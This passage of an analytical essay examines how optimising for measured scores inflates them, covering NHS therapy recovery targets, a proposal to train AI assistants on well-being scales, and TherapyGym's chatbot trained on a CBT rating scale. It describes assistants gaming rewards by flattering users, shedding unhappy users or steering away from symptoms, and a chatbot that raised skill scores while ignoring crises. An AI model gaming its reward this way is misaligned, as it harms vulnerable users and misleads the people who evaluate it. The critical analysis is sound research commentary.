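Some therapists have described more direct ways to improve the figures. Elizabeth Cotton, a researcher at Cardiff Metropolitan University, surveyed 650 of the service's workers in 2019. In a conference announcement from the British Sociological Association (2021), she reported that 41% had been asked to manipulate data about patients' progress. Some managers had encouraged therapists to coach patients to answer positively, or to repeat questionnaires until the answers were positive. One therapist had been advised to complete forms for clients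 "to get the best results". Another had been told not to upload questionnaires showing that a patient still had an anxiety disorder, so that the patient would count as recovered.

NHS officials replied that patients give their answers when therapists are absent, according to The Independent's *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims* (2021). That makes coaching during the session harder, but it doesn't prevent a therapist from asking for another questionnaire, leaving one out or filling one in for a patient who has stopped attending.

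The 41% is a share of therapists rather than records, so a therapist asked once in ten years counts the same as one asked every week, and some of those asked will have refused. The announcement includes no response rate, and therapists with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. It also describes the coached questionnaires as asking for patients' views on the service, which may mean satisfaction forms rather than the PHQ-9. The survey is good evidence that some managers applied improper pressure, but it cannot show how much this changed the national recovery rate.

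### The case for the service

The service's most important safeguard is that it collects scores from almost everyone who completes treatment. *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England* reports a rate of 97%, compared with less than 40% in earlier psychological therapy services. Patients with missing scores tend to have done worse, so those earlier services probably overestimated their results. Weekly questionnaires solve much of this problem because the service already has a recent score for any patient who stops coming. However, they also make it possible to choose a favourable last score.

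The service also publishes results for each local area, which *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)* describes as rare in mental health care. Outsiders could calculate the 12% and 16.7% figures only because the NHS had published the numbers.

Oparina and colleagues provide the best answer to the objection that patients might have recovered without treatment. They used records of 1,246,792 patients who started treatment between April 2016 and December 2018. Because demand exceeded supply, some patients waited much longer than others after their initial assessment for their first treatment session. The researchers compared how much treated patients' scores changed between assessment and their last session with how much waiting patients' scores changed between assessment and their first session. Both groups included patients who happened to apply when they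 felt worst, so much of the regression to the mean should cancel out.

Compared with waiting, treatment raised the chance of reliable recovery by 43 percentage points, lowered PHQ-9 scores by an additional 5.1 points, and reduced the chance of reliable deterioration by about eight percentage points. The design depends on waiting times being unrelated to how patients would have fared. In support of this, the groups had similar characteristics, and waiting time had almost no correlation with PHQ-9 scores (0.017).

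The estimate still has weaknesses. It covers only patients who finished treatment and attended at least three sessions, although the effects on reliable recovery and improvement remained positive when the researchers made extreme assumptions about dropouts. The median wait was three to five weeks, while a typical course lasts six to twenty, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for time. A therapist could also end treatment after seeing a good score, but nobody scheduled a waiting patient's first session in response to one. Both groups answered the same PHQ-9 that the service uses for its target, so the comparison cannot be used to detect whether therapy changed how patients interpreted the questions or made them want to please their therapist.

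The Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which patients also completed, offers a check on the PHQ-9 results because no national recovery target uses it. It measures how far patients' problems interfere with work, home life and relationships. Treatment lowered this score by 5.7 points out of 40, or 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 for the PHQ-9. This gap is weaker evidence of score inflation than a similar gap between two school tests would be, because the two scales measure different things and a person's working life may recover more slowly than their mood. The check is also not fully independent, because patients completed both scales for the same therapist.

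Tax records provide a measure of outcomes that therapists can't influence by coaching patients' answers. *The effect of adult psychological therapies on employment and earnings* (Rzepnicka, Sharland and colleagues, 2026) linked treatment records to tax and census data for 842,127 people and compared those who completed treatment with those who dropped out. Completing treatment raised the chance of being in paid work by 1.5 percentage points seven years later, and raised monthly earnings by up to £17. Among people looking for work, the chance of employment rose by up to 3.1 points. Earnings often dip before people seek help, so some increase would be natural recovery, but the gains took people above their earlier peak.

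People who drop out may differ in ways that the researchers could not measure, and therapists may be more likely to record treatment as complete when a patient has improved. Both could exaggerate the benefit. But the comparison group had received some therapy, which would hide part of any benefit. A randomised trial of a similar Norwegian service found effects more than twice as large, while a Danish study found none. The employment results make it more likely that the service helps patients, but because employment is only loosely connected to depression, they do not show whether a five-point fall in the PHQ-9 is accurate.

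### Whether the PHQ-9 itself is inflated

The recovery rate rose from about 40% early in the national rollout to 50% in 2017. Therapists may have become more skilful, services may have become better at deciding whom to treat, or staff may have learned how to meet the target. The published rates cannot separate these explanations, because they count every patient who crosses the threshold as recovered, whether or not the patient has actually recovered.

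In Kentucky and Texas, researchers could compare the rise in scores on the state's test with the change on NAEP. England has no equivalent for these years because nobody repeatedly gave diagnostic interviews to random samples of the service's patients. The improvement in PHQ-9 scores is unlikely to be entirely inflation, since treated patients did much better than those waiting for treatment and some of the benefit appears in tax records. But the evidence does not show how much of the improvement is inflation, or whether inflation grew as services pursued the target.

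A chatbot developer could reproduce several of these problems without anyone falsifying a score. Reporting results only for users who return at least once makes the recovery rate look better, and using each user's last score before they leave may do the same. If the developer then tunes the app to raise that rate, they could end up favouring versions that lose unhappy users early or encourage users to stop after a good week.

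## The proposal to train assistants on well-being scales

People ask general-purpose AI assistants about their relationships, habits and hard decisions. Companies train these assistants mostly on approval. Raters compare two replies, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that they optimise and evaluate for long-term well-being instead of approval.

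Anderson and colleagues mainly argue that the reply somebody wants to hear can differ from the one that serves them best. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated over weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, yet a rater who sees one reply at a time would never penalise it. Retention targets and usage-based prices also give companies an incentive to prolong conversations, even when the user would benefit from less. Anderson and colleagues also cite a study in which people readily followed AI advice but were no better off for it. They would keep ordinary approval training for tasks such as coding and summarising.

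The proposal defines well-being as how people function and how their lives go over days, weeks or longer, not their mood at the end of a chat. It argues that validated questionnaires can measure several of these outcomes, which makes them "useful optimization targets". The detailed plan is more cautious. Companies would send opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, use them first for evaluation, and train on them only "where validated". The plan suggests the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale only for evaluation in studies. The proposal does not mention WEMWBS, but WEMWBS is a fair test of it because it is the same kind of instrument. Among 79 students in the WEMWBS validation study, its scores correlated at 0.73 with the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

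The qualifier "where validated" matters a great deal because ordinary validation studies do not test whether a score remains valid under optimisation, and Anderson and colleagues do not describe a study that would.

### Three ways to build a reward

The proposed reward that is easiest to collect scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user to live with ambiguity, inviting them to consider another person's perspective, and offering emotional support without endorsing everything they believe. The developer gets a score immediately, without questioning anyone. But researchers would first have to show that these behaviours lead to better outcomes. A model might also learn to be vague about everything, which a crude scorer could count as helping with ambiguity.

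The most demanding method compares whole series of conversations. The developer asks users how things turned out, then trains the model to prefer conversations that led to clarity over those that left users saying "I wish I'd seen it sooner". The developer doesn't have to work out which message made the difference, but does need reports from many users.

A value model costs less than that. It predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, so the developer can give a reward after every message. Anderson and colleagues recommend a technique called potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus at each step:

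F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is the predicted outcome at the current point in the conversation, s′ is the next point, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. If γ is 1 and the developer sets Φ to zero at the end, the bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting point.

Suppose the value model initially predicts a two-point rise in WEMWBS. A flattering message raises the prediction to six, which earns the assistant a bonus of four. At the end the prediction drops to zero, which subtracts six points and leaves a total of −2. Any conversation with the same starting prediction ends with the same total, so inflating the prediction gains nothing overall, and only the user's real follow-up score separates good conversations from bad ones.

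This protection disappears if most users never complete the follow-up and the developer substitutes the final prediction, because the assistant then keeps the reward it gained through flattery. Shaping also does not improve the choice of objective, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. If the assistant can inflate the WEMWBS score itself, it will still learn to do so.

### Noise, privacy and paternalism

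Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up scores can be sparse and biased. *Evaluating the responsiveness of the Warwick Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale (WEMWBS)* (Maheswaran, Weich and colleagues, 2012) shows how large the problem can be. It reanalysed 12 studies of programmes meant to improve mental health or well-being. In one, a trial of online CBT training, individual changes in WEMWBS had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, and 64% of the data were missing. With that much variation, a developer comparing two versions of an assistant would need about 930 completed follow-ups per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference. If the same share of data were missing, the developer would have to recruit about 2,600 users per version.

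A large company could do this to compare two finished versions. Reinforcement learning compares far more variations and has to use one score as feedback on every message the user received. Noise is therefore a stronger objection to training on the scale than to evaluating with it.

The missing answers also introduce bias. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of eight remote health studies in which participants stayed for a median of 5.5 days, less than the two weeks that the PHQ-9 and WEMWBS cover. It also cites a study of a mental health app in which people whose depression did not improve stopped completing the PHQ-9 sooner than people who got better. Rewarding only completed follow-ups could therefore favour assistants that lose unhappy users, which is also the problem with recovery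 rates.

To protect privacy, Anderson and colleagues propose that companies collect as little data as possible about users' well-being, and only from users who opt in. However, users who opt in may differ from those who refuse.

Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by proposing that users choose the assistant's role. A "concierge" does what users ask, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them. The assistant would briefly justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

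These safeguards make it harder for the assistant to bully anyone, but the developer still defines well-being. Someone who chooses the coach has not agreed that a good fortnight is one in which they felt relaxed and had energy to spare. A medical student before her exams may be tense and tired and still be living as she wants to. Anderson and colleagues make a similar point with the example of an athlete who is proud of a painful training session.

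### The evidence for WEMWBS

Good evidence supports WEMWBS as a survey instrument. Tennant and colleagues found that students' scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.77 with measures of positive mood, psychological functioning and general well-being, though each comparison used fewer than 80 people.

The original study did not establish whether WEMWBS was sensitive to change. Maheswaran and colleagues reanalysed 12 studies, in which the average change ranged from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 10.6. They concluded that the scale detects change, and that a rise of three points in one person exceeds the standard error of measurement. The stricter reliable change index requires a change of about eight points.

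But they had assumed that well-being improved in every study, and they had no outside criterion to check this. Only three of the 15 before-and-after studies they found had a control group. If participants had merely learned to give more cheerful answers, the scale would have looked just as responsive. Shah, Cader and colleagues (2018) reported in *Responsiveness of the Short Warwick Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale (SWEMWBS)* that scores on a seven-item version rose from 19.3 to 23.3 over four sessions of cognitive hypnotherapy. This rise of about one standard deviation shows that scores can change a lot, but it doesn't explain why they changed.

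Studies of measurement invariance have mostly compared groups of people. Yadav, Arias de la Torre and colleagues (2025), in *Internal structure, reliability and cross-cultural validity of the Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale*, used survey data from 13,940 people in Catalonia, Denmark and the UK. They found configural, metric and scalar invariance, although one index of fit was poor throughout. The German *Validation of the Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale for the Mental Health Surveillance* found scalar invariance across sex and age. Marmara, Zarate and colleagues (2022), in *Warwick Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale (WEMWBS)*, did not find scalar invariance between men and women in an online sample of 386 adults. The failure came mainly from the item "I've had energy to spare", on which men averaged 2.97 and women 2.38.

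A developer can deal with differences between groups by randomising users. It is harder to tell whether WEMWBS works the same way before and after somebody spends months using an assistant, and none of these studies followed people over time. *Longitudinal Evaluation of the Mental Health Continuum- Short Form (MHC-SF)* found that the items of a similar 14-item scale worked the same way at four points over nine months. However, its participants were a general panel of 1,932 Dutch adults, and nobody was trying to raise their scores.

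The seven-item version came from a stricter analysis. Stewart-Brown, Tennant and colleagues (2009), in *Internal construct validity of the Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-being Scale (WEMWBS)*, applied the Rasch model to the answers of 779 Scottish adults. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no items, the model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

where P is the chance that a person endorses an item, θ is the person's well-being and b is the level of well-being the item expresses. Nothing else about the person should matter. The 14 items fitted poorly. At the same level of well-being, for example, men rated themselves more confident than women did. The researchers removed items until seven remained that did fit. Scores on the short version had a correlation of 0.954 with scores on the full one.

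When items fit the model, analysts can convert the raw total into a scale with equal intervals. On the short version, a rise in the raw total from 20 to 25 converts to a rise of 3.8 points, and a rise from 30 to 35 converts to 8.0. A developer who used the raw total as a reward would treat the two rises as equal.

Stewart-Brown and colleagues suggested that some items fitted badly because mental well-being was still a new idea to many people, and that answers might change as the public learned more about it. An assistant that teaches its users about well-being could therefore cause a response shift.

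### Fourteen positive statements

Agreement bias is the tendency to choose a higher option whatever the statement. On an all-positive scale like WEMWBS, it always raises the total. Suppose this tendency adds an average of a points to each answer. The WEMWBS total rises by 14a. On a scale with seven positive and seven negative statements, the developer would reverse the scores of the negative ones, and the bias would cancel:

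7a − 7a = 0

All 14 WEMWBS items are positively worded, whereas its predecessor, the Affectometer 2, balanced positive and negative items. If a tendency to agree raised each item's score by a quarter of a point, the WEMWBS total would rise by 3.5 points, more than the three-point threshold for change in one person. Invariance tests would probably miss such a uniform change. Nobody seems to have tested whether using an agreeable assistant for months makes people answer this way.

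People who overstate their cheerfulness may also understate their misery, so balanced wording does not remove the bias that comes from wanting to look well. Tennant and colleagues tested for this bias in 115 students. WEMWBS scores correlated at 0.18 with impression management (deliberately presenting oneself well) and at 0.35 with self-deception (sincerely holding too favourable a view of oneself). The Satisfaction with Life Scale correlated more strongly with both, at 0.34 and 0.40, though only 62 students completed it. The self-deception result is more worrying here, because a flattering assistant encourages that kind of sincere overestimate.

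### Items that flattery could raise

Some WEMWBS answers depend heavily on how people judge themselves, and an assistant can influence that judgement without helping them change anything. The mechanisms in this table are hypothetical.

| Statement | How an assistant could raise the answer | What might not improve | In the short version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling good about myself | Constant praise | How the user treats other people | No |
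| Feeling loved | Affectionate messages | The user's friendships | No |
| Optimistic about the future | Reassurance | The user's prospects | Yes |
| Dealing with problems well | Approval of every decision | The problems | Yes |
| Thinking clearly | Agreement with the user's reasoning | Mistakes in that reasoning | Yes |
| Able to make up my own mind | Support for whatever the user already thinks | Reliance on the assistant | Yes |

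If each of these answers rose by one option, the full score would rise by six points and the short-form score by four. Yadav and colleagues found that "feeling good about myself" was the item most closely tied to overall well-being in the UK and Denmark. This makes it very informative in an ordinary survey, but it is one of the easiest items for an assistant to influence.

Somebody who neglects their friends to talk to an assistant may score lower on "I've been feeling close to other people", so the scale offers some protection against rewarding this behavior. But if a developer trained on the total score, larger gains on other items would outweigh that loss.

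People who feel good about themselves are better off in one respect, but Anderson and colleagues reject momentary good feeling as the goal. They delay the questionnaire to separate such feeling from lasting benefit, and flattery should have little influence on answers given two months after someone's last conversation. But a daily user of a flattering assistant is still being flattered when the follow-up arrives. A delayed questionnaire can also penalize honest advice. A man who ends a bad relationship after a frank conversation may well feel less loved and less cheerful two weeks later, even if he is glad of it a year on.

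### Predicting the questionnaire from the conversation

One way to fill in missing scores is to estimate them from what users write. Tieleman and colleagues, who all work for Slingshot AI, the maker of the mental health chatbot Ash, built such a predictor for the PHQ-9. They propose using it to monitor depression and do not suggest training a chatbot on it.

They used data from 3,953 people who had completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation with Ash and had exchanged at least ten messages in their first week. They adapted Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model, to predict PHQ-9 totals from those conversations. They added 2,413 people without questionnaire scores because too few of the original users had low scores. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated scores for 521 of the added people, and an earlier version of the predictor estimated the rest.

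On 422 held-out users, the predictor had an AUC of 0.88 at the cut-off of 10. Its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the real scores and were off by four points on average. They clustered towards the middle of the scale. Of 127 users with severe depression, it placed only 51 in the severe range, and it correctly placed just one of the 29 with minimal symptoms. An AI-assisted review found that one conversation in ten contradicted the user's own questionnaire answers, so some of the error comes from the questionnaires.

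These results provide little evidence about how well the predictor detects change. Its average error of four points is close to the five-point threshold for improvement, and Tieleman and colleagues say it needs testing on changes within the same person before anyone uses it for alerts. Training also used each user's questionnaire score from before the first conversation, even if the user felt much better by the end of the week, so it did not teach the predictor to register that improvement.

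A chatbot rewarded for low predicted PHQ-9 scores could also learn to avoid topics that lead users to mention symptoms. Suppose a woman who sleeps badly tends to mention it when the conversation turns to her evenings. The chatbot learns to talk about her holiday plans instead. Her predicted score falls, although her sleep has not improved and she would give the same PHQ-9 answers as before. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who do not mention a symptom may still have it.

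The chatbot's own words could also lower the prediction, because the predictor uses both sides of the conversation. Tieleman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Burdisso and colleagues in which many models that estimated depression from interview transcripts relied on the interviewer's scripted questions instead of what the participants said.

Predicted scores therefore add a term to the earlier formula for a version's average improvement:

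P = C + B + T + e

As before, C is the real effect on depression, B is the effect on questionnaire answers alone, and e is luck. T is the effect on the conversation alone. If C, B and T vary equally and independently between versions, only a third of the winner's lead comes from the real effect on depression, even with unlimited users, compared with half when users complete the questionnaire themselves.

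Even if a questionnaire measures depression accurately and a model predicts the questionnaire scores accurately, the model's predictions may not track depression well. Suppose the PHQ-9 correlates at 0.8 with a careful interviewer's ratings of depression. A predictor that correlates at 0.67 with the PHQ-9 could then correlate with the interviewer's ratings anywhere from 0.09 to 0.98. The correlation would be 0.54 if the predictor's errors were unrelated to the questionnaire's.

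The AUC of 0.88 comes from ordinary conversations, which nobody had shaped to lower the prediction. Once a chatbot has learned to lower it, the conversations will differ from those the predictor was tested on. A developer could retrain the predictor on new conversations and new PHQ-9 scores, but collecting those scores requires the questionnaires the predictor was supposed to replace.

### Well-being or engagement

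No single scale captures all of well-being, and the choice of scale can change the result. Yadav and colleagues found average WEMWBS scores of 58.6 in Catalonia, 52.2 in Denmark and 49.7 in the UK, but the World Happiness Report and the European Social Survey both rated Denmark highest of the three. The choice of scale can also change which assistant ranks highest.

Anderson and colleagues propose training on several objectives at once, with explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. Using several measures should help against reallocation, because a gain on one that came at the expense of another would be visible. It helps less against flattery, because someone who has come to overestimate how well they are doing will probably score too high on both the Satisfaction with Life Scale and WEMWBS.

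Proponents respond to doubts about measurement by arguing that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a convincing reason to measure well-being. Even a biased well-being score might be a better training target than time spent in the app, since some of what raises the score would probably help users.

But a company could train on neither engagement nor WEMWBS. It could reward individual replies for the behaviours that Anderson and colleagues list, and use WEMWBS follow-ups to check whether users' lives improve. Anderson and colleagues argue that changing only the product's features is not enough, because a model trained for approval will keep undermining those features. That is a good argument for changing the training, but the training can change without using the questionnaire as the reward. A company that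 did train on WEMWBS would be tempted to advertise the higher score as proof that its assistant improves lives, a claim that few people would believe if it were based on hours of use instead.

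## TherapyGym: a clinical rating scale used as a training reward

Stanford's *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) trained a chatbot directly on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which rates the therapist instead of the patient. Supervisors use it to judge how well somebody delivers CBT. The study had no real patients. One language model played the patient, a second played the therapist, and a third scored their conversations. The therapist model learned from those scores. The first version of the paper appeared in February 2026, and a later revision changed several of the figures.

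### What the scale rates

The CTRS has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66. Six cover general skills, such as setting an agenda, asking for feedback and understanding the patient. The other five cover skills specific to CBT, such as choosing a strategy for change and assigning homework. Raters normally judge a complete session. By convention, therapists in CBT trials need a score of at least 40, according to *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*. In that study, trained raters' scores for the same 15 sessions had an intraclass correlation of 0.61.

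An observer fills in the CTRS, so a change in how a patient interprets questions after treatment cannot affect the score. But a therapist can score well even if the patient does not improve. Anyone who trains a model on the CTRS therefore has to show that higher scores mean better therapy and that better therapy in this sense helps patients.

### From a simulated patient to a reward

Each conversation starts with a patient profile. One describes a man who feels worthless without other people's approval, and who gets excited about building a website, then loses confidence and gives up. Huang and colleagues took 106 such profiles from an earlier project and used software to expand them to 13,093. Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, plays the patient. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, plays the therapist, with instructions to act as a professional CBT therapist and be "colloquial and concise".

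Each side writes five messages, which Huang and colleagues consider roughly equal to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. The judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reads all ten turns alongside the scoring rules. It scores the 11 skills and flags any of four safety failures: giving medical opinions or recommending medication, failing to address a crisis, failing to address abuse, and failing to address severe problems in daily functioning.

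The reward for a conversation is

R = Σ wᵢ(sᵢ / 6) − Σ λⱼfⱼ

where sᵢ is the score on skill i, and fⱼ is 1 if the judge flags safety failure j and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers nine of the 11 skills, because the researchers dropped two on which clinicians agreed poorly. Every skill weight wᵢ is 1 and every safety penalty λⱼ is 0.1.

Taken literally, this formula subtracts only 0.1 from the reward for ignoring a suicidal patient, less than the 0.167 it adds for one more point on one skill. However, the paper describes its training curves as showing a weighted average, and their axis stops at 0.7, so the code probably divided the skill total by nine. A safety failure would then cancel out 5.4 skill points. The published formula therefore leaves it uncertain how strongly training discouraged safety failures.

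The training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the therapist model talk to each simulated patient four times and compares the four conversations. If their rewards are 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, the method subtracts their average, 0.35, from each and divides by their standard deviation, 0.11, which gives about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. It then makes everything the therapist wrote in the two higher-scoring conversations a little more likely, and everything it wrote in the two lower-scoring ones a little less likely.

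If the judge overrates all four conversations by the same amount, the error has no effect because subtracting the average removes it. But dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences, so when the four conversations are almost equally good, minor quirks of the judge determine which habits the training strengthens. The main run used 17,920 conversations, took less than four and a half hours and cost about $700, so a developer can cheaply train a model to score well on a scale.

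### The results

Two clinicians trained in CBT, both co-authors of the paper, rated 20 conversations from the untrained model and 20 from the trained one without knowing which was which. The judge scored the same conversations. Skill scores in this table are averages of the nine rewarded skills, rescaled from 0 to 1. Safety failure rates are averages of the four individual failure rates.

| Measure | Rated by | Untrained | Trained |
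|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, February version | Clinicians | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Skill, revised version | Clinicians | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Skill, both versions | Judge | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Safety failures, both versions | Clinicians | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Safety failures, both versions | Judge | 0.38 | 0.13 |

An average of 0.57 corresponds to about 38 points out of 66, just short of the 40 that trials require, although this average covers nine skills and a very short session. In an example on the project's website, a simulated patient said that writing down her feelings made her feel exposed. The untrained model suggested grounding techniques or breathing exercises. The trained model asked where in her body she felt the fear most, and later proposed that she sit with someone for five minutes without talking.

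The untrained model's low score partly reflects its instructions, which did not mention agendas or homework. In a comparison added in the revision, Huang and colleagues used software to rewrite the instructions based on the judge's feedback, without training the model. This raised the judge's average score from 0.23 to 0.49, compared with 0.59 for reinforcement learning. Better instructions alone therefore produced nearly three quarters of the gain. A chatbot that sets an agenda because its instructions say so has still set one, but the fourfold rise may overstate how much the training taught it about therapy.

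Training the model to imitate human CBT therapists lowered its score from 0.23 to 0.15. This may be because a therapist in an hour-long session can use several replies to listen, while a chatbot with five replies must fit in an agenda, a technique and some homework to score well. If so, the short format rewards hurried therapy in a way that a full session would not.

### What the clinicians could check

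In conversations with seven ordinary models, none of them trained to raise the judge's scores, the judge's skill scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with clinicians' scores. In the 23 of these conversations that two clinicians rated, the clinicians' scores correlated at 0.58 with each other. The judge therefore agreed with a clinician about as well as another clinician did, although its correlation on agenda-setting was only 0.30.

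The blinded ratings after training are better evidence. In the revised figures, the clinicians' ratings rose by 0.42 and the judge's by 0.43, so hardly any of the improvement depended on peculiarities of the judge. Two other language models also rated the trained chatbot higher, by 0.33 and 0.48. An outside clinician rated ten conversations from each model, and the average was 0.19 before training and 0.69 after. Huang and colleagues also tried a crude way to inflate the judge's scores, inserting CBT jargon into old conversations, but the average fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228.

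All these raters used the CTRS, and all of them read conversations with simulated patients. If the scale gives credit for something that does not help patients, the judge and the clinicians will both give credit for it. This is like asking a second examiner to mark Kentucky's state test again, which would reveal careless marking but not whether pupils had learned to read better. The gain under the judge can be written as

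G = H + P + J

where H is the gain that human raters would see with human patients, P is the extra gain that appears only with simulated patients, and J is the extra gain that appears only under the judge. The clinicians' ratings suggest that J is small. They say nothing about P, or about whether H would make anyone less depressed.

The revision reports a test on 133 sessions from AnnoMI, a public collection, in which the judge gave good sessions an average of 0.41 and bad ones 0.13. It calls them "real clinician-led therapy sessions", but *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) describes them as staged demonstrations from training videos. According to *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025), the people in them are actors, and the quality labels come from the videos' titles and descriptions. The sessions also demonstrate motivational interviewing,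 a different method from CBT. A judge that can recognise a deliberately bad demonstration may still miss the differences between two competent therapists.

### Safety scores under pressure

The clinicians and the judge disagreed more about safety. After training, the chatbot failed to address a crisis in 20% of conversations by the clinicians' ratings and 10% by the judge's. The average rate across all four kinds of failure was 20% by the clinicians' ratings and 13% by the judge's.

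In the February version, Huang and colleagues reported that the judge's safety flags were 99% accurate. In the revision, they instead report a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.90, averaged over the kinds of failure that occurred. The judge caught most of the failures that clinicians had marked but raised many false alarms. The published counts for 97 conversations imply an accuracy of 80%. A judge that never flagged anything would have scored 82%, because most conversations had no failure of any given kind.

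In those conversations, the judge flagged 129 failures and the clinicians flagged 71. The judge therefore over-reported failures in ordinary conversations but under-reported them in the trained chatbot's. Training could cause this by favouring the kinds of failure that the judge misses. The evidence is weak, because the gap after training is about six of 80 yes-or-no judgements, and the earlier conversations came from different models.

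When the chatbot was trained without the safety penalty, its average skill score from the judge still rose from 0.16 to 0.53, but its safety failure rate also rose, from 0.38 to 0.43. With the penalty, the failure rate after training was 0.13. The chatbot trained without the penalty failed to address a crisis in 70% of conversations, yet it scored 0.87 for understanding the patient, higher than the 0.77 of the chatbot trained with the penalty.

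Huang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had learned to "game" the skill scores. The rise from 0.38 to 0.43 could easily be chance, so a safer conclusion is that better CBT scores brought no improvement in safety. The CTRS has no item for handling a crisis, which makes this an omitted element in Koretz's terms. A human therapist who scores well on the CTRS has normally also learned to deal with suicidal patients, but a chatbot trained only on the scores isn't rewarded for learning this.

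### The two skills left out of the reward

TherapyGym dropped guided discovery (helping patients reach their own conclusions) and the application of CBT techniques. Clinicians' agreement was only 0.23 for guided discovery and 0.35 for applying CBT techniques, on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Since neither skill affected the reward, both could serve as audit items.

The February results leave out the two unrewarded skills, but the revision includes the judge's scores for them. Guided discovery rose from 0.11 to 0.75 and application of techniques from 0.07 to 0.63. Both gains were larger than the average gain of 0.37 on the nine rewarded skills. Similar gains appeared with two patient simulators not used in training. This is evidence against reallocation, at least from these two skills to the nine rewarded ones.

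The scores on the two unrewarded skills are weaker evidence than audit questions in a school test would provide. The same judge scored all 11 skills at once, so a good general impression could have raised every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. The published clinician ratings cover only the nine rewarded skills. Clinicians had also disagreed about what good guided discovery looks like, so a score of 0.75 is hard to interpret.

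A smaller study found that a judge's scores on different scales can be closely correlated. In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) trained a chatbot to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT. He used a fidelity scale and an empathy scale to choose the best 50 of 100 synthetic training transcripts, then had a language model score the finished chatbots on the same two scales. The judge's empathy scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.87 with three of the fidelity subscales. Empathy and fidelity may go together in these conversations, or the judge's scores on both scales may reflect a single overall assessment. Adding a second scale offers little protection if the same judge scores both.

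### Whether better scores mean better outcomes

Human therapists' CTRS scores are a poor predictor of their patients' outcomes. *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)* cites four studies that found weak associations between competence in CBT and patients' outcomes, and three that found none. The scale was derived from a model of how cognitive therapy should work, not from evidence about which behaviours help patients.

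Some evidence does link competence to outcome. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012), five trained raters watched two videotaped sessions for each patient in a trial. Their competence ratings significantly predicted improvement on two measures, which separate assessors had rated. But the raters used a scale designed for that treatment. The result suggests that competence predicts outcome when the scale fits the disorder, and it gives less support to a general scale such as the CTRS.

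A weak correlation among trained therapists also does not prove that the skills are useless, because most of these therapists are reasonably good and a correlation is hard to detect when people differ little. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, 29 therapists scored between 28 and 54 out of 72 on the revised scale in role-plays. Even the lowest score is equivalent to 0.39, far above the untrained chatbot's 0.15. Going from no agenda, technique or homework to a fair amount of each might help patients much more than going from competent to excellent.

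But this gain might also help patients less than the same gain in a human therapist. A therapist who has learned to set a good agenda has usually also learned to remember last month's session and to notice when a patient is hiding something. A high score is partly a sign of this wider experience. Reinforcement learning can produce the rated behaviours without it, so we cannot infer from studies of human therapists how much patients would benefit from a chatbot's higher score.

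### Psychiatrists playing the patients

In October 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind tested a model trained on simulated patients with people in their place. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct a first psychiatric interview, suggest diagnoses and plan treatment. They used the same group-relative method, with other Gemini models as the patients and the judge. Their safety penalties were much heavier than TherapyGym's. Recommending a treatment that was dangerous for that patient subtracted 3 points from the reward, which was the most the clinical score could add.

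For the main test, 32 psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, the same psychiatrist talked to the trained and untrained models at least 48 hours apart, without knowing which was which. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts, mainly with items adapted from a British clinical examination. These scores were closer to an audit measure than the TherapyGym ratings were, because the scoring items differed from the training rubric. The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs (76.7%).

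The size of the gain depended heavily on who played the patient and who did the scoring.

| Patients | Scored by | Standardised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | Psychiatrists | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrists | Gemini | 1.48 |
| Simulated | Gemini | 2.11 |

The standardised gain is the average difference between the two models' scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Inconsistent scoring increases that standard deviation, which makes the gain smaller. Only one psychiatrist scored each transcript, so some of the gap between 0.71 and 1.48 may come from inconsistent human scoring rather than overly high scores from the judge.

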